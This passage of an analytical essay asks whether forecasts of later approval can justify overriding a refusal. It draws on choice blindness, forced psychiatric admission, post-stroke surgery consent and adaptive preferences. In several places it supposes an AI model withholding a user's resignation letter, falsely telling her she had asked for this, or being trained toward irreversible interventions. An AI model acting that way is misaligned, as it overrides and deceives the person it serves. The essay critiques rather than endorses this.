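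Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found the same thing with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They secretly reversed two statements in a survey that 160 people had just filled in. When the participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally marked. Other laboratories have also observed this "choice blindness", which is among the better established of these effects.

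Choice blindness casts doubt on asking a person for her reasons as a test of her later approval. If she can defend a choice she never made, a fluent defence isn't good evidence that she would have agreed beforehand. An assistant could also wrongly tell her that she had once asked it to hold late-night letters, and she might believe this and explain why it was sensible.

### Adjusting to what has happened

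People also tend to cope with bad events better than they expect. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) called this "immune neglect" because people forget that they have a kind of psychological immune system. In one of their studies, university teachers predicted how happy they would be in the first years after a decision on tenure (a permanent post). On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they didn't. Former colleagues who had got tenure in recent years reported about 5.2, and those who had been denied it reported about 4.7.

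The study compares different people, and those whom failure had hit hardest may have been less willing to answer. The method is also disputed. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that many experiments ask people to predict how they will feel about an event but later ask how they feel in general. When the two questions match, predictions are more accurate. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied that many studies avoid this problem and still find exaggerated predictions. People probably do often overestimate how long or how badly an event will upset them, but the size of the error is uncertain.

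This is no reason to hold the user's resignation letter, because she would probably adjust to resigning as well as to staying. But it can tempt someone who overrides a refusal to argue that the person objects because she expects to be miserable, that her expectation is probably exaggerated, and that she will be fine. Doctors face a much more serious version of this argument when patients adjust to a disability.

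How well people adjust to an outcome may depend on whether they can still change it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught students to print photographs and let each keep one of their two favourites. Some had a few days to swap it for the other, and the rest had to make a final decision. Those who couldn't swap liked their photograph more afterwards. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference. Given a choice between a course that allowed a swap and one that didn't, about two thirds of students chose the one that did. The effect of being unable to swap is plausible but less secure than the effect of choosing, because it rests on fewer and smaller studies and seems not to have been tested on the scale of the dissonance replication.

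If it does hold more widely, it creates a problem for anyone who trains an AI on later approval. A user whose resignation letter is still in the drafts folder can send it at breakfast, but a resignation that her manager has already accepted is much harder to undo, so she might come to terms with it sooner. Training that rewards her eventual approval could therefore favour interventions that people can't reverse, even though most people, if asked beforehand, would prefer to be able to change their minds.

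## Involuntary psychiatric admission

In many countries, doctors can admit people with a severe mental illness to hospital against their will. In 1975 Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law and medicine at Harvard, proposed a test for when this is defensible. Peele's (1976) review of Stone's book *Mental Health and Law* describes the test as whether the patient, once rational again, would thank the doctors for locking her up and treating her. Stone called this the "Thank You Theory" of civil commitment, the legal process for such admissions. It looks like Predictive Glad applied by a doctor. Researchers have since asked many patients, after their admission, what they thought of it.

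### What else Stone required

Stone required more than predicted thanks. According to another reviewer, Jonas Robitscher, he also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal that the patient was not competent to make, and a decent institution that could be expected to treat her. He would leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law. Peele adds that if a patient protested against one of the harshest treatments, such as psychosurgery or electroconvulsive therapy, Stone wanted a judge to hear the case first.

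The test that Robitscher quotes is whether a reasonable person with the patient's illness would give up some freedom, in that particular hospital, for the results that treatment gets in similar cases. This is hypothetical consent, not a forecast about the patient, who might never forgive her doctors for a treatment that most reasonable people would have chosen.

Stone's conditions exclude most patients. *An empirical comparison of the Stone and dangerousness criteria for civil commitment* applied them to 503 people and found that only 35 qualified, 32 of whom already met the criteria in Massachusetts law. The follow-up studies mostly cover people detained under ordinary laws, so they test the slogan better than they test Stone's full proposal.

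### How many patients approve

The largest study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, by Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, recruited patients in eleven European countries between 2003 and 2005. Patients rated how their admission now seemed to them, from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted any rating above 5 as approval. After one month 55 per cent approved, and after three months 63 per cent did.

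*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) reanalysed data from ten of the countries. Of 2,030 detained patients, 1,353 answered the question at three months, and 847 of them (62.6 per cent) approved. The other 506, whom the paper describes as disapproving, include people who chose the neutral middle of the scale. In the eleven-country data, 11 per cent chose the middle, and only about a quarter rated their admission as more wrong than right.

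A linked study in 22 English hospitals got a less favourable result. A year after being admitted, 40 per cent of the 396 patients whom researchers could still interview thought their admission had been justified.

*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999) examines whether patients in the MacArthur Coercion Study changed their minds. American researchers interviewed 433 voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of admission, and 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of 64 who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed it now said they hadn't. But among involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital, 61 per cent still denied it at follow-up.

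Some newer studies are smaller. For *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu (2023) interviewed 131 South African patients as they left hospital. *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, a Japanese web survey from 2018, included a few people whom a prefectural governor had ordered into hospital. In *Coercion in psychiatric care*, Shah and Basu (2010) summarise a London study that followed patients who had lacked the capacity to decide about treatment when they arrived.

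| Study | When patients answered | What they approved of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priebe and colleagues, eleven countries | One month | Being admitted | 55% |
| Priebe and colleagues, eleven countries | Three months | Being admitted | 63% |
| The 22 English hospitals | One year | Being admitted | 40% |
| MacArthur study, patients who first denied needing hospital | Some weeks after discharge | They had needed hospital | 52% |
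| Shozi and colleagues | At discharge | The stay was necessary | 62% |
| Japanese survey, governor's orders | After the admission | The admission was necessary | 68% (19 people) |
| London study, capacity regained | Within about a month | The right decisions were made for them | 83% |
| London study, capacity not regained | Within about a month | The right decisions were made for them | 41% |

Shah and Basu also cite a review of earlier research in which between 33 and 81 per cent of patients thought their admission was justified or the treatment had helped.

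### Why the figures differ so much

That range combines answers to two different questions. A patient who says the treatment helped is expressing outcome approval, but she may still think nobody should have forced it on her. Even the European question is ambiguous, because it asks whether it was right to admit her without mentioning that she was admitted against her will. Someone who thinks she belonged in hospital but should have had more time to agree could reasonably answer 9.

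Approval also varies with when people are asked. In Europe it rose between the first month and the third, by which time most people had presumably got over the worst of their illness. In 20 of the English hospitals it rose from 45 to 50 per cent over the same period, but at one year it was 40 per cent across all 22. Perhaps people became less forgiving once they were back at home. The change could also reflect who answered, because the researchers reached different numbers of people each time.

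At one month, half of the European patients were still in hospital, where they depended on the staff for their release. Kenneth Donaldson, who spent 14 years trying to get out of a Florida state hospital, insisted that the doctors kept him there partly because he wouldn't admit to being mentally ill. A patient who has heard such stories has a good reason to tell an interviewer that it was right to admit her. Independent researchers conducted the European interviews, which helps if patients believe the researchers are independent. Patients may also understate their approval, since someone who has argued with her doctors for weeks may find it hard to back down in front of them.

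The MacArthur interviews avoid most of this problem. The patients were living in the community, under no legal compulsion to have treatment, and the researchers promised them confidentiality. The patients also hadn't simply become more cheerful about everything, since their views of how much coercion they had faced and how fairly others had treated them stayed the same.

Some of the people who approve later never objected. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* (Hustoft, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 366 of 1,232 involuntary patients in Norway (29.7 per cent) said on arrival that they wanted to be admitted. A doctor may use compulsion on a willing patient for fear that she will change her mind and leave. If she approves three months later, her view has not changed, so her approval is not evidence about whether doctors may override a refusal.

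### The patients who gave no answer

In the ten-country analysis, 677 of the 2,030 patients gave no answer at three months. If all of them disapproved, or all of them approved, the true rate would be:

Lowest: 847 / 2,030 = 41.7%

Highest: (847 + 677) / 2,030 = 75.1%

The 62.6 per cent approval rate excludes the missing patients, so a majority of all patients could have been against admission. It is unlikely that all or none of the missing patients approved, but a moderate difference between them and the others would also matter. If the missing patients approved at half the rate of the others, the overall figure would be about 52 per cent.

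The 2,030 were only some of the 4,212 eligible patients in the same ten countries. Another 687 had left or run away before they could be interviewed, 684 were too unwell, and 811 refused. The share of all eligible patients who approved could be anywhere from 20 to 88 per cent, depending on how those who gave no answer would have responded. Some of the national figures are even less certain. Sweden had the lowest approval at three months, 46 per cent, based on 54 of 306 eligible patients. Italy had the highest, 86 per cent, based on 102 of 280.

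Priebe and colleagues found that the patients they followed up resembled those they lost in age, sex, diagnosis and a few other respects. This is only slightly reassuring, because patients who are alike in these ways can have opposite opinions of the same ward. The MacArthur researchers had better evidence, because they knew whether each patient had thought at the start that they needed hospital, and those who had denied it were no harder to find later. They still couldn't know whether the people they lost had changed their minds as often as the people they found.

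Of the 137 patients Shozi and colleagues approached, 131 took part. But the researchers did not sample at random, and treating doctors told patients about the study and referred those who were willing. The high response rate therefore gives no information about patients the researchers did not approach.

### What a 63 per cent forecast means for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital detains 1,000 people because it expects each to have a 63 per cent chance of approving three months later. If the forecast is right, 630 will approve and 370 won't. Going by the European answers, about 110 of the 370 will be neutral and the other 260 will think their admission was more wrong than right.

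Whether that is acceptable depends on how the two possible mistakes compare. If approval were the only consideration, detaining all 1,000 would be better than detaining none of them as long as detaining someone who won't approve is less than 1.7 times as bad as failing someone who would have (630 divided by 370). The missing answers make this figure very uncertain:

| Assumption about the missing patients | Approve | Don't approve | Break-even ratio |
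|---|---|---|---|
| They resemble those who answered | 630 | 370 | 1.7 |
| All of them disapprove | 417 | 583 | 0.7 |
| All of them approve | 751 | 249 | 3.0 |

Including people who wanted to be admitted also makes the forecast look more accurate. If 300 of the 1,000 wanted admission, as in Norway, and all of them still approve, then only 330 of the 700 who objected later approve, or 47 per cent. The break-even ratio for those 700 is 0.9. This calculation mixes data from different countries, but the result is close to the MacArthur figures, in which about half of those who had denied needing hospital changed their minds, and 39 per cent of the involuntary patients among them did. For patients whose refusal the doctors overrode, a forecast of later approval is probably not much better than a coin toss.

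A hospital would do better if it could tell which patients will later approve, but the known predictors are poor. In Europe, women, people with schizophrenia and people living alone approved less often, but in the English study people living alone approved more often. The English patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to think a year later that their admission had been justified. That could help a doctor decide how to treat a patient or whether to keep her, but not whether to admit her, because her satisfaction is only known after admission.

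Howard's principle also requires a forecast for the alternative, but nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would have been glad if the doctors had let them go home. Some would have recovered there, and some might have killed themselves. Priebe and colleagues note that ethical and practical reasons may rule out a randomised trial. Doctors can also have grounds for detention that don't depend on later approval. If a patient would otherwise have died, there is still a case for admitting her even if she remains angry about it.

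### Does recovery make the later view better?

A defender of Stone can say that the refusal and the later approval don't deserve equal weight. A woman who refuses hospital because she believes the nurses are spies would decide differently if she were well, and her view three months later is better informed. The MacArthur researchers quote a careful version of this argument by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. He says later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, doctors may have been right not to give the refusal "excessive value".

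The London study gives this argument its best support because it comes closest to meeting Stone's condition that the patient be incompetent to refuse. Of 35 patients who regained the capacity to decide about treatment, 29 said that the right decisions had been made for them. Of 49 who answered but had not regained it, 20 said the same. Some of these patients had entered hospital without being formally detained, but approval was about as common among those who had been detained.

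However, a doctor admitting a patient doesn't know whether that patient will be one of the 35. Of the 115 people in the study who initially lacked capacity, 29 (25 per cent) were known to have regained it and approved within about a month. More would probably have done so with longer treatment. But the 83 per cent approval rate covers only people for whom the treatment worked, so using it as a forecast on the day of admission assumes that the treatment will work.

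The MacArthur researchers found no sign that the sickest patients changed their minds most often, as might be expected if illness explained the refusals. Patients who revised their view had been no more ill at admission than those who didn't, and patients who denied needing hospital had milder symptoms on average than those who accepted it. Some of those who denied it may have been right. This is only weak evidence against illness as the explanation, because people with severe symptoms can still be able to make a decision, and a delusion about something the decision depends on can impair the judgment of a patient who has few other symptoms.

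Critics of the argument object, more basically, that "insight" often means agreeing with the doctor. Shozi and colleagues found that 69 per cent of patients with good insight felt relieved about their admission, against 40 per cent of those with poor insight. But they measured insight with a scale that gives patients a higher score for saying, among other things, that their stay in hospital was necessary and that they need medication. To some extent, then, the finding is that patients who approve of their admission are more likely to feel relieved about it.

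The same assumption can affect how researchers explain disapproval. Priebe and colleagues suggest that patients with schizophrenia may approve less often because they more often lack insight. That may be true, and the researchers also say that the level of disapproval raises questions about the ethics of detention. But if approval always shows that a patient has recovered and disapproval always shows that she hasn't, no answer she gives could count against the admission. The assumption also leaves out other reasons for approving, such as the pressure to accept what one can no longer change, which research on dissonance describes.

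A test of capacity is better than a test of insight because it examines how someone reaches a decision and doesn't require her to reach a particular one. But it still depends partly on whether she agrees with her doctors. The London researchers' interview covers whether the patient appreciates her situation, which partly means accepting that she is ill and that treatment might help. The same researcher assessed capacity and then asked for the patient's opinion. It would be safer if a second person, who doesn't know that opinion, judged capacity. Researchers would then have to take the disapproval of patients with capacity at face value, including that of the six in London who had recovered and did not say that the decisions had been right. Patients who have recovered can also write down what they want doctors to do if they fall ill again.

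### Approving of the admission but not of the force

Hospitals often also seclude, restrain or forcibly medicate the people they detain. In the ten-country study, 770 of the 2,030 patients experienced at least one of these coercive measures in their first four weeks. McLaughlin and colleagues define forced medication as giving drugs against the patient's will, either by holding her down or through strong psychological pressure from at least three members of staff.

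Forced medication was the only measure clearly linked to patients' later views of their admission. Of the patients who were forcibly medicated, 57.7 per cent approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for symptoms, diagnosis, sex and country. They found no such link for seclusion, but only 84 patients had been secluded, so they could easily have missed one.

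The 57.7 per cent comes from a question about the admission, so it does not measure approval of forced medication. A patient could believe that the hospital saved her life and still think that the staff should not have pinned her to a bed. Researchers who asked more specific questions got much less favourable answers. Shozi and colleagues mention a Greek study in which 80 per cent of participants thought that measures such as seclusion were unnecessary and traumatising. In research that Shah and Basu describe, 51 per cent of committed patients and 38 per cent of voluntary patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person during their care.

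Patients can think an admission was necessary without being pleased about it. At discharge, 62 per cent of the South African patients said that their stay had been necessary and 58 per cent were relieved about the admission, but only 37 per cent were pleased about it. Nearly three quarters reported a high level of coercion, and the share was only slightly lower, at 70 per cent, among those with good insight.

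The MacArthur researchers concluded that "thank you" was a somewhat misleading name for the theory. Patients who came to believe they had needed to be in hospital did not seem grateful for having been forced into it. Similarly, in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026), many participants accepted in retrospect that inpatient or compulsory care had been necessary, especially to restore their nutrition, although their view of the treatment was negative overall.

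Many patients who object have an alternative in mind. When Katsakou and colleagues interviewed people about why their detention had been right or wrong, those who thought it wrong said that doctors could have managed their problems with less coercion. Others were ambivalent: they agreed that they had needed treatment urgently and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that help in the community or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. If asked only whether the admission was right, these patients cannot report both that they needed treatment and that a less coercive option might have been enough.

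Stone partly allowed for this by asking for a separate hearing before the harshest treatments. A hospital that relies on later approval would likewise need separate forecasts for the admission, the injection and the locked room, and would have to ask patients whether something milder would have been enough in each case.

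## Brain surgery after a severe stroke

After a very large stroke, most patients can't say whether they want treatment, whereas psychiatric patients can usually tell their doctors that they object to being in hospital. Surgeons have only a day or two after the stroke to decide whether to remove part of the skull.

These strokes happen when the artery that supplies much of one side of the brain becomes blocked. In some patients the damaged tissue swells so much that it pushes the rest of the brain out of place, and about 80 per cent of them die within a week, even in intensive care. Decompressive hemicraniectomy gives the brain room to swell. Surgeons remove a piece of skull at least 12 centimetres across, enlarge the membrane underneath, and put the bone back later. The operation can prevent death from the swelling, but it doesn't repair the stroke damage.

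In *Hemicraniectomy in Older Patients with Extensive Middle-Cerebral-Artery Stroke*, Jüttler, Unterberg and colleagues (2014) report DESTINY II, a German trial that randomly assigned 112 patients over 60 to surgery or to intensive care alone. Only 7 of the 49 patients in the surgery group gave their own consent beforehand. The others were mostly too drowsy, confused or language-impaired from the stroke to do so, and relatives, legal representatives or independent doctors consented for them. If nobody can speak for a patient, the surgical team may decide alone, as Kwan, Schneider and Ullman (2019) explain in *Decompressive Craniectomy*, a review mainly about head injuries.

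### Survival and disability

Stroke researchers measure disability with the modified Rankin scale. Olivecrona and Honeybul (2017), in *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable outcome*, describe its levels in roughly these terms:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No symptoms |
| 1 | Symptoms, but able to carry out all usual activities |
| 2 | Slight disability; can look after own affairs without help |
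| 3 | Moderate disability; needs some help but can walk alone |
| 4 | Moderately severe disability; can't walk or attend to bodily needs without help |
| 5 | Severe disability; bedridden, incontinent and in need of constant care |
| 6 | Dead |

Younger and older patients had quite different results a year after the stroke. The figures for people aged 60 or under come from three European trials that researchers pooled in 2007.

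| After one year | 60 or under, surgery | 60 or under, no surgery | Over 60, surgery | Over 60, no surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 2 or 3 | 43% | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| Score of 4 | 31% | 3% | 32% | 11% |
| Score of 5 | 4% | 5% | 19% | 8% |
| Dead | 22% | 71% | 43% | 76% |

Among patients over 60, surgery lowered the death rate by 33 percentage points, but nearly all the additional survivors had a score of 4 or 5. *Decompressive hemicraniectomy as a salvage therapy in the Neuro-ICU* (2026), a more recent analysis of 14 trials with 1,003 patients, confirms that the operation saves many lives and finds no significant difference in how many patients survive with severe disability. But it counts every score from 0 to 4 as a good outcome, and patients with a score of 4 can't walk or wash without help.

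### How a score of 4 became a favourable result

Many stroke trials had counted only scores of 3 or lower as favourable. The researchers who pooled the three European trials also counted a score of 4. According to Olivecrona and Honeybul, they justified this on the grounds that disabled survivors had responded positively about the surgery when asked whether they regretted it. Surgeons call this kind of answer retrospective consent. Other doctors disputed the new threshold, and the trial researchers replied the same year in *Assessing the benefits of hemicraniectomy* (2007).

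The measured benefit of surgery for older patients depends heavily on which scores researchers count as a good outcome. In DESTINY II, 38 per cent of the surgery group and 18 per cent of the control group had a score of 4 or better after six months. This was the trial's main result, and Jüttler and colleagues describe it as an increase in survival without severe disability. If they had counted only scores of 3 or better, they would have found no significant benefit. According to LITFL's *Lifting the lid on a ‘proven therapy’*, a commentary for critical-care doctors, researchers often choose such thresholds arbitrarily.

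Olivecrona and Honeybul go further and say that the pooled European trials could show a better clinical outcome only because of the new definition. That claim seems too strong for patients aged 60 or under, since surgery doubled the share with a score of 2 or 3.

Using retrospective consent in this way also hides the survivors who don't give it. Schmidt, Heinemann and colleagues (2011), in *Cognition after malignant media infarction and decompressive hemicraniectomy*, asked 20 survivors whether they would choose the operation again if they could turn back time. Seven said no, including six of the 13 who had a score of 4. A trial that counts a score of 4 as favourable would record those six as successes.

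### What patients and relatives said

Schwiddessen, Malinova and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, studied a different operation, for bleeding inside the brain. Surgeons in Göttingen guided a thin tube into the clot and dissolved it with a drug. An average of about six years later, a researcher telephoned patients or their proxies and asked whether, looking back, they would have agreed to the operation. Of the 58 who answered, 52 (89.7 per cent) said yes.

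| Who answered | About whom | Would have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 patients | Themselves | 27 (100%) |
| 17 proxy respondents | Living patients who couldn't take part | 14 (82%) |
| 14 proxy respondents | Patients who had since died | 11 (79%) |

Schwiddessen and colleagues emphasise that approval was high even after a poor outcome, at 19 of 25. But they count death as a poor outcome, and 14 of those 25 patients had died. The other 11 were alive with a score of 4 or 5, and the answer was yes for eight of them. The finding that people accept serious disability after this operation is therefore based on eight answers, some of which may have come from relatives.

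A much larger study, *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* (Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues, 2010), got a far less favourable result. The researchers followed 704 people who had been in a German intensive care unit for brain and nerve diseases, and asked them a year later whether, given how things had turned out, they would agree again to the emergency treatment, such as a breathing tube.

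| Condition after one year | Would agree again |
|---|---|
| Score of 0 or 1 | 94% |
| Score of 2 or 3 | 76% |
| Score of 4 or 5 | 19% |
| Dead (relatives answered) | 38% |

Among people with a score of 4 or 5 after a stroke caused by a blocked artery, only 4 of 68 answers were yes. Yet more than 90 per cent of all respondents were satisfied with the hospital stay, however disabled the patient was. The satisfaction question covered how staff had looked after and informed the family. A hospital that asked only about satisfaction would not have learned that nearly half of its patients or their relatives wouldn't agree to the treatment again.

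The 19 per cent mostly reflects the opinions of relatives, who answered for 89 of the 98 patients with a score of 5. But 59 patients with a score of 4 or 5 answered for themselves. Even if these 59 gave all 30 of the positive answers recorded for patients with those scores, only about half of them would agree again.

Why the two studies differ so much is unclear. Kiphuth and colleagues included many diseases, asked after one year instead of six, and lost track of only 29 patients, so they probably heard from more of the people who were unhappy. The Göttingen researchers heard about fewer than a third of those who left hospital alive. The approval rates for the skull operation itself fall between those of the two studies. In the intensive care study, 11 of the 14 patients who had the operation agreed to it in retrospect, and Kwan and colleagues cite a study of 28 patients in which about four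 in five did.

All these questions come after the patient knows the outcome. The operation was a gamble, and someone who can walk again may just be glad that it succeeded, like Howard's child whose parent won on the slot machines. In Göttingen, the answer was yes for all 33 patients with a score of 3 or better. To measure later endorsement, researchers would also need to ask whether the doctors were right to take the risk without knowing how it would turn out.

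### Approval without the operation

DESTINY II is unusual because it also asked people who had not had surgery, "Do you, in retrospect, consent to the treatment you received?" Among survivors, 63 per cent of the surgery group said yes, but so did 53 per cent of those treated without it. The percentages match 17 of 27 people and 8 of 15, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two groups come out about equal in this comparison, which is the one Howard's principle requires, but it leaves out the dead, and many more people died without surgery. Of everyone whose survival status was known after a year, 17 of 47 (36 per cent) in the surgery group were alive and approved of their treatment, compared with 8 of 62 (13 per cent) in the other group. That favours operating unless surviving and disapproving is much worse than dying, and some people think it is worse. In the intensive care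 study, relatives of the dead agreed in retrospect twice as often as people with a score of 4 or 5 or their relatives.

### The disability paradox

People with serious disabilities often report a better quality of life than others expect. Researchers call this the disability paradox, and it may explain why healthy people reject outcomes that many survivors accept. After a presentation about the operation and its results, Olivecrona and Honeybul asked 609 Swedish health workers what disability they would accept if they survived. Only 30.5 per cent said they would accept a score of 4 or 5.

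*ESICM LIVES 2016* (Sivakumar, Taccone and colleagues, 2016), a collection of conference abstracts, includes a similar survey of 773 Australian health workers. Before the researchers explained the disability paradox, 52.7 per cent said they would consent to the operation to save their lives, but only 8.7 per cent considered a score of 4 or 5 acceptable. Many may have been hoping for a better result than most patients get. Honeybul was also the senior author of the survey. He and Olivecrona admit that his well-known opposition to calling a score of 4 favourable may have influenced the answers.

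There are two main explanations of the paradox. One is that healthy people forecast badly. They imagine being unable to walk and forget the friends, meals and television they would still have, and they underestimate how well people cope. The other is that survivors have changed the standard by which they judge their lives. Olivecrona and Honeybul suggest that people who accept such a disability have "recalibrated" what they expect from life. In the shopping experiments, the first explanation would correspond to a customer who was wrong about the television, and the second to one who no longer cares about picture quality.

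Researchers could test these explanations by asking healthy people to predict how often a survivor with a score of 4 is in pain, laughs, sees friends or feels bored during particular days, and asking survivors to record the same things. If the survivors' days were much better than predicted, the healthy people had forecast badly. If the predictions were accurate but survivors rated the same days more highly than healthy people did, the two groups were using different standards.

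Another test would follow people at high risk of a stroke and have them rate their lives beforehand. Suppose a woman rates her life at 70 out of 100 before the stroke and 65 afterwards. If she then says her old life was a 95, her scale has probably shifted, although she may also be remembering the past too fondly. The studies described here questioned survivors only after they fell ill, so they can't separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

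Olivecrona and Honeybul mention a survey of stroke survivors, most of whom still thought that surviving in need of constant help would be unacceptable. This is some evidence against the idea that healthy people think so only because they know little about severe disability, but perhaps many of the survivors had recovered well and knew little about it either.

A survivor who changes her standards isn't necessarily making a mistake. Whether her approval should count less because she adjusted to what she had left depends on one's view of adaptive preferences.

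Survivors can also approve of the operation without thinking their life is good, since they need only prefer that life to being dead. In DESTINY II, 16 of the 22 surgery patients with a recorded rating put their health at 50 or below on a scale from 0 to 100. Thirteen of Schmidt and colleagues' 20 patients were depressed, so at least six of the 13 who would choose surgery again were depressed.

### Patients and their relatives

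The Göttingen patients who answered for themselves rated their quality of life at 64 out of 100 on average, while relatives who answered for other patients gave an average of 39. The patients in the second group were about ten years older, more disabled and in some cases dead, so the gap doesn't show that relatives rate patients' quality of life too low. To test that, researchers would have to ask each patient and a relative separately about that patient's quality of life.

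Relatives also have interests of their own. As Kiphuth and colleagues point out, the time and money they spend on care may affect their answers. A husband exhausted from lifting his wife might say that she wouldn't want to live like this. Another husband, who agreed to the operation on his wife's behalf, might find it painful to admit that he chose wrongly, and so say that she would approve. These biases work in opposite directions, so no simple correction of proxy answers will fix them.

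### The people who can't be asked

Of the 312 patients who had the Göttingen operation, only 27 later answered for themselves. By the time of the study:

- 98 had died in hospital and 10 had gone into palliative care.
- 100 had died after leaving hospital.
- 24 could not be traced.
- 80 were known to be alive, and 33 of these had no part in the study, either in person or through a relative.

A psychiatric patient who misses an interview still has an opinion, but a stroke patient who died on the ward never formed one about her later life. Her relatives can only guess what she would have thought of an operation that didn't save her, or that gave her a few more months.

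Patients who can't communicate may well have an opinion, but nobody can find out what it is. In DESTINY II, 25 of the 42 survivors could not adequately answer the question about consent because of severe language or mental problems. Carers could answer for them, so the 63 per cent includes many second-hand judgments, and Jüttler and colleagues therefore advise caution. Schmidt and colleagues avoided part of the problem by studying only people whose stroke had spared the side of the brain that controls speech, so their results don't cover patients who lost their language.

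Even when people can speak, it is not always clear how much they understand. Eighteen of Schmidt and colleagues' 20 patients met the formal criteria for dementia. The researchers report that cognitive impairment made no difference to whether people would choose surgery again, but they could hardly have detected a difference with only two unimpaired patients.

Other people decline to take part. Schmidt and colleagues found 11 survivors at a second hospital, in Jena, and only three agreed to be examined. Someone who bitterly regrets having survived has little reason to spend a day helping the hospital with its research. But the tests were also long and tiring, so those who refused weren't necessarily unhappy with the operation.

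### Can retrospective consent replace informed consent?

Olivecrona and Honeybul accept that it is difficult to say an operation was against a patient's interests if she survives and doesn't regret it. But they argue that her later approval can't replace informed consent, which requires a competent person to understand the likely results and decide beforehand. In their view, it may show only that she has adapted to a disability she would once have rejected.

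But the surgeon can't wait for informed consent. If he does nothing, the patient will probably die, so refusing to operate also relies on a guess about what she would want. Kiphuth and colleagues say that doctors in emergencies assume that most people would agree to treatment. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice in research, where doctors enrol a patient immediately and obtain consent later. A patient who objects to a study can usually still withdraw, but it is too late for her to refuse an operation that has already saved her life.

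This reply justifies making some forecast, but it doesn't settle what the surgeon should forecast. He could predict what the patient would choose now if she understood the situation, as a P4 is meant to do, or what she will think in a year. Someone like the Swedish health workers might refuse the surgery now but approve of it a year later. If the patient has left no instructions and her relatives don't know her wishes, the survivors' answers are useful evidence about the life she might have, and using them doesn't override any refusal.

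The case is different if the patient has refused treatment in advance. Christine Roffe, a professor of medicine at Keele University who was not involved in DESTINY II, told MDedge that people's view of disability often changes after a stroke. The Hospitalist reports that she went much further, saying that people who refuse treatment in a living will might be just as happy after a stroke as before it, and that this raises the question of whether patients should be allowed to make this decision at all.

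The trial can't support that. Only 17 of its survivors could answer for themselves, and people with a clear written refusal were probably less likely to have the operation. If so, the survivors who approve are mostly people who had never refused, and their answers are weak evidence of what someone who had refused would say. A living will is also a competent person's decision about her own body. If she wrote that she would rather die than depend on others for washing and dressing, the evidence that she might adapt is a weak reason to ignore what she wrote, though it is a good reason for her doctor to discuss the decision with her while she is well.

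## Adaptive preferences

In 1944, the year after a famine killed perhaps three million people in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta. *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), by the economist Amartya Sen, reports that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows.

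The widows were probably less healthy than they reported. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, points out that Indian women died at higher rates than men until about age 35 or 40, yet typically reported no more illness. The widows have become a standard example of adaptive preferences, which Howard suspected in the old clown. Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that people with such preferences have typically scaled back their desires to what is probable or possible. If this is common, a forecast of later approval can be correct merely because the person will have stopped expecting anything better.

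### What the widows' answers show

The survey is weaker evidence of adaptive preferences than its fame suggests. Sen himself attributes women's low reporting of illness both to their having less education and to their accepting discomfort and illness as part of ordinary life. Only the second is a kind of adaptation. A widow who had never seen a doctor might not have known that her breathlessness was a sign of disease. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with diagnostic tests and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so many of the people who didn't report it had probably not resigned themselves to it. Age could also explain part of the gap in Singur. Widowers could remarry more easily than widows, so those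 who had not may have been older or sicker.

Sen's comparison of Indian states also suggests that what people know affects how much illness they report. Around 1990, people in Kerala could expect to live more than 70 years, against an average of 57 for India, but Kerala had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Its people could read and had good access to doctors, so they were healthier and more aware of what was wrong with them. A government that judged its health service by how few people reported illness would have ranked Kerala's the worst in the country.

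In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) tested whether people in different circumstances judge the same health differently. They asked 2,311 Indian adults how many years of perfect health would be as good as ten years in each of a set of imagined, standardised states of health. Someone who answers six years values the state at 0.6. They list age, religion, region, family circumstances and current illness as factors that affected the answers, but not sex, education or income. They conclude that differences in how people judge health can't explain inequalities in reported illness.

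That conclusion is probably too strong. A widow might rate an imagined life of severe pain as badly as anyone else would and still regard her own pain as not worth mentioning. But people who were ill rated the same imagined states lower than healthy people did. This counts against a simple story of adaptation, because lowered standards would have led them to rate those states higher.

None of this weakens Sen's main argument, which doesn't depend on the survey. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen thinks the man's satisfaction isn't enough to show that he is doing well. His contentment may also keep him poor. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen argues that people who attach little value to their own well-being tend to get a worse deal from their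 families. He cites Maria Mies's study of women in Narsapur who made lace for the world market. They worked at home and thought of lace-making as a spare-time activity, so they couldn't bargain for a fair wage.

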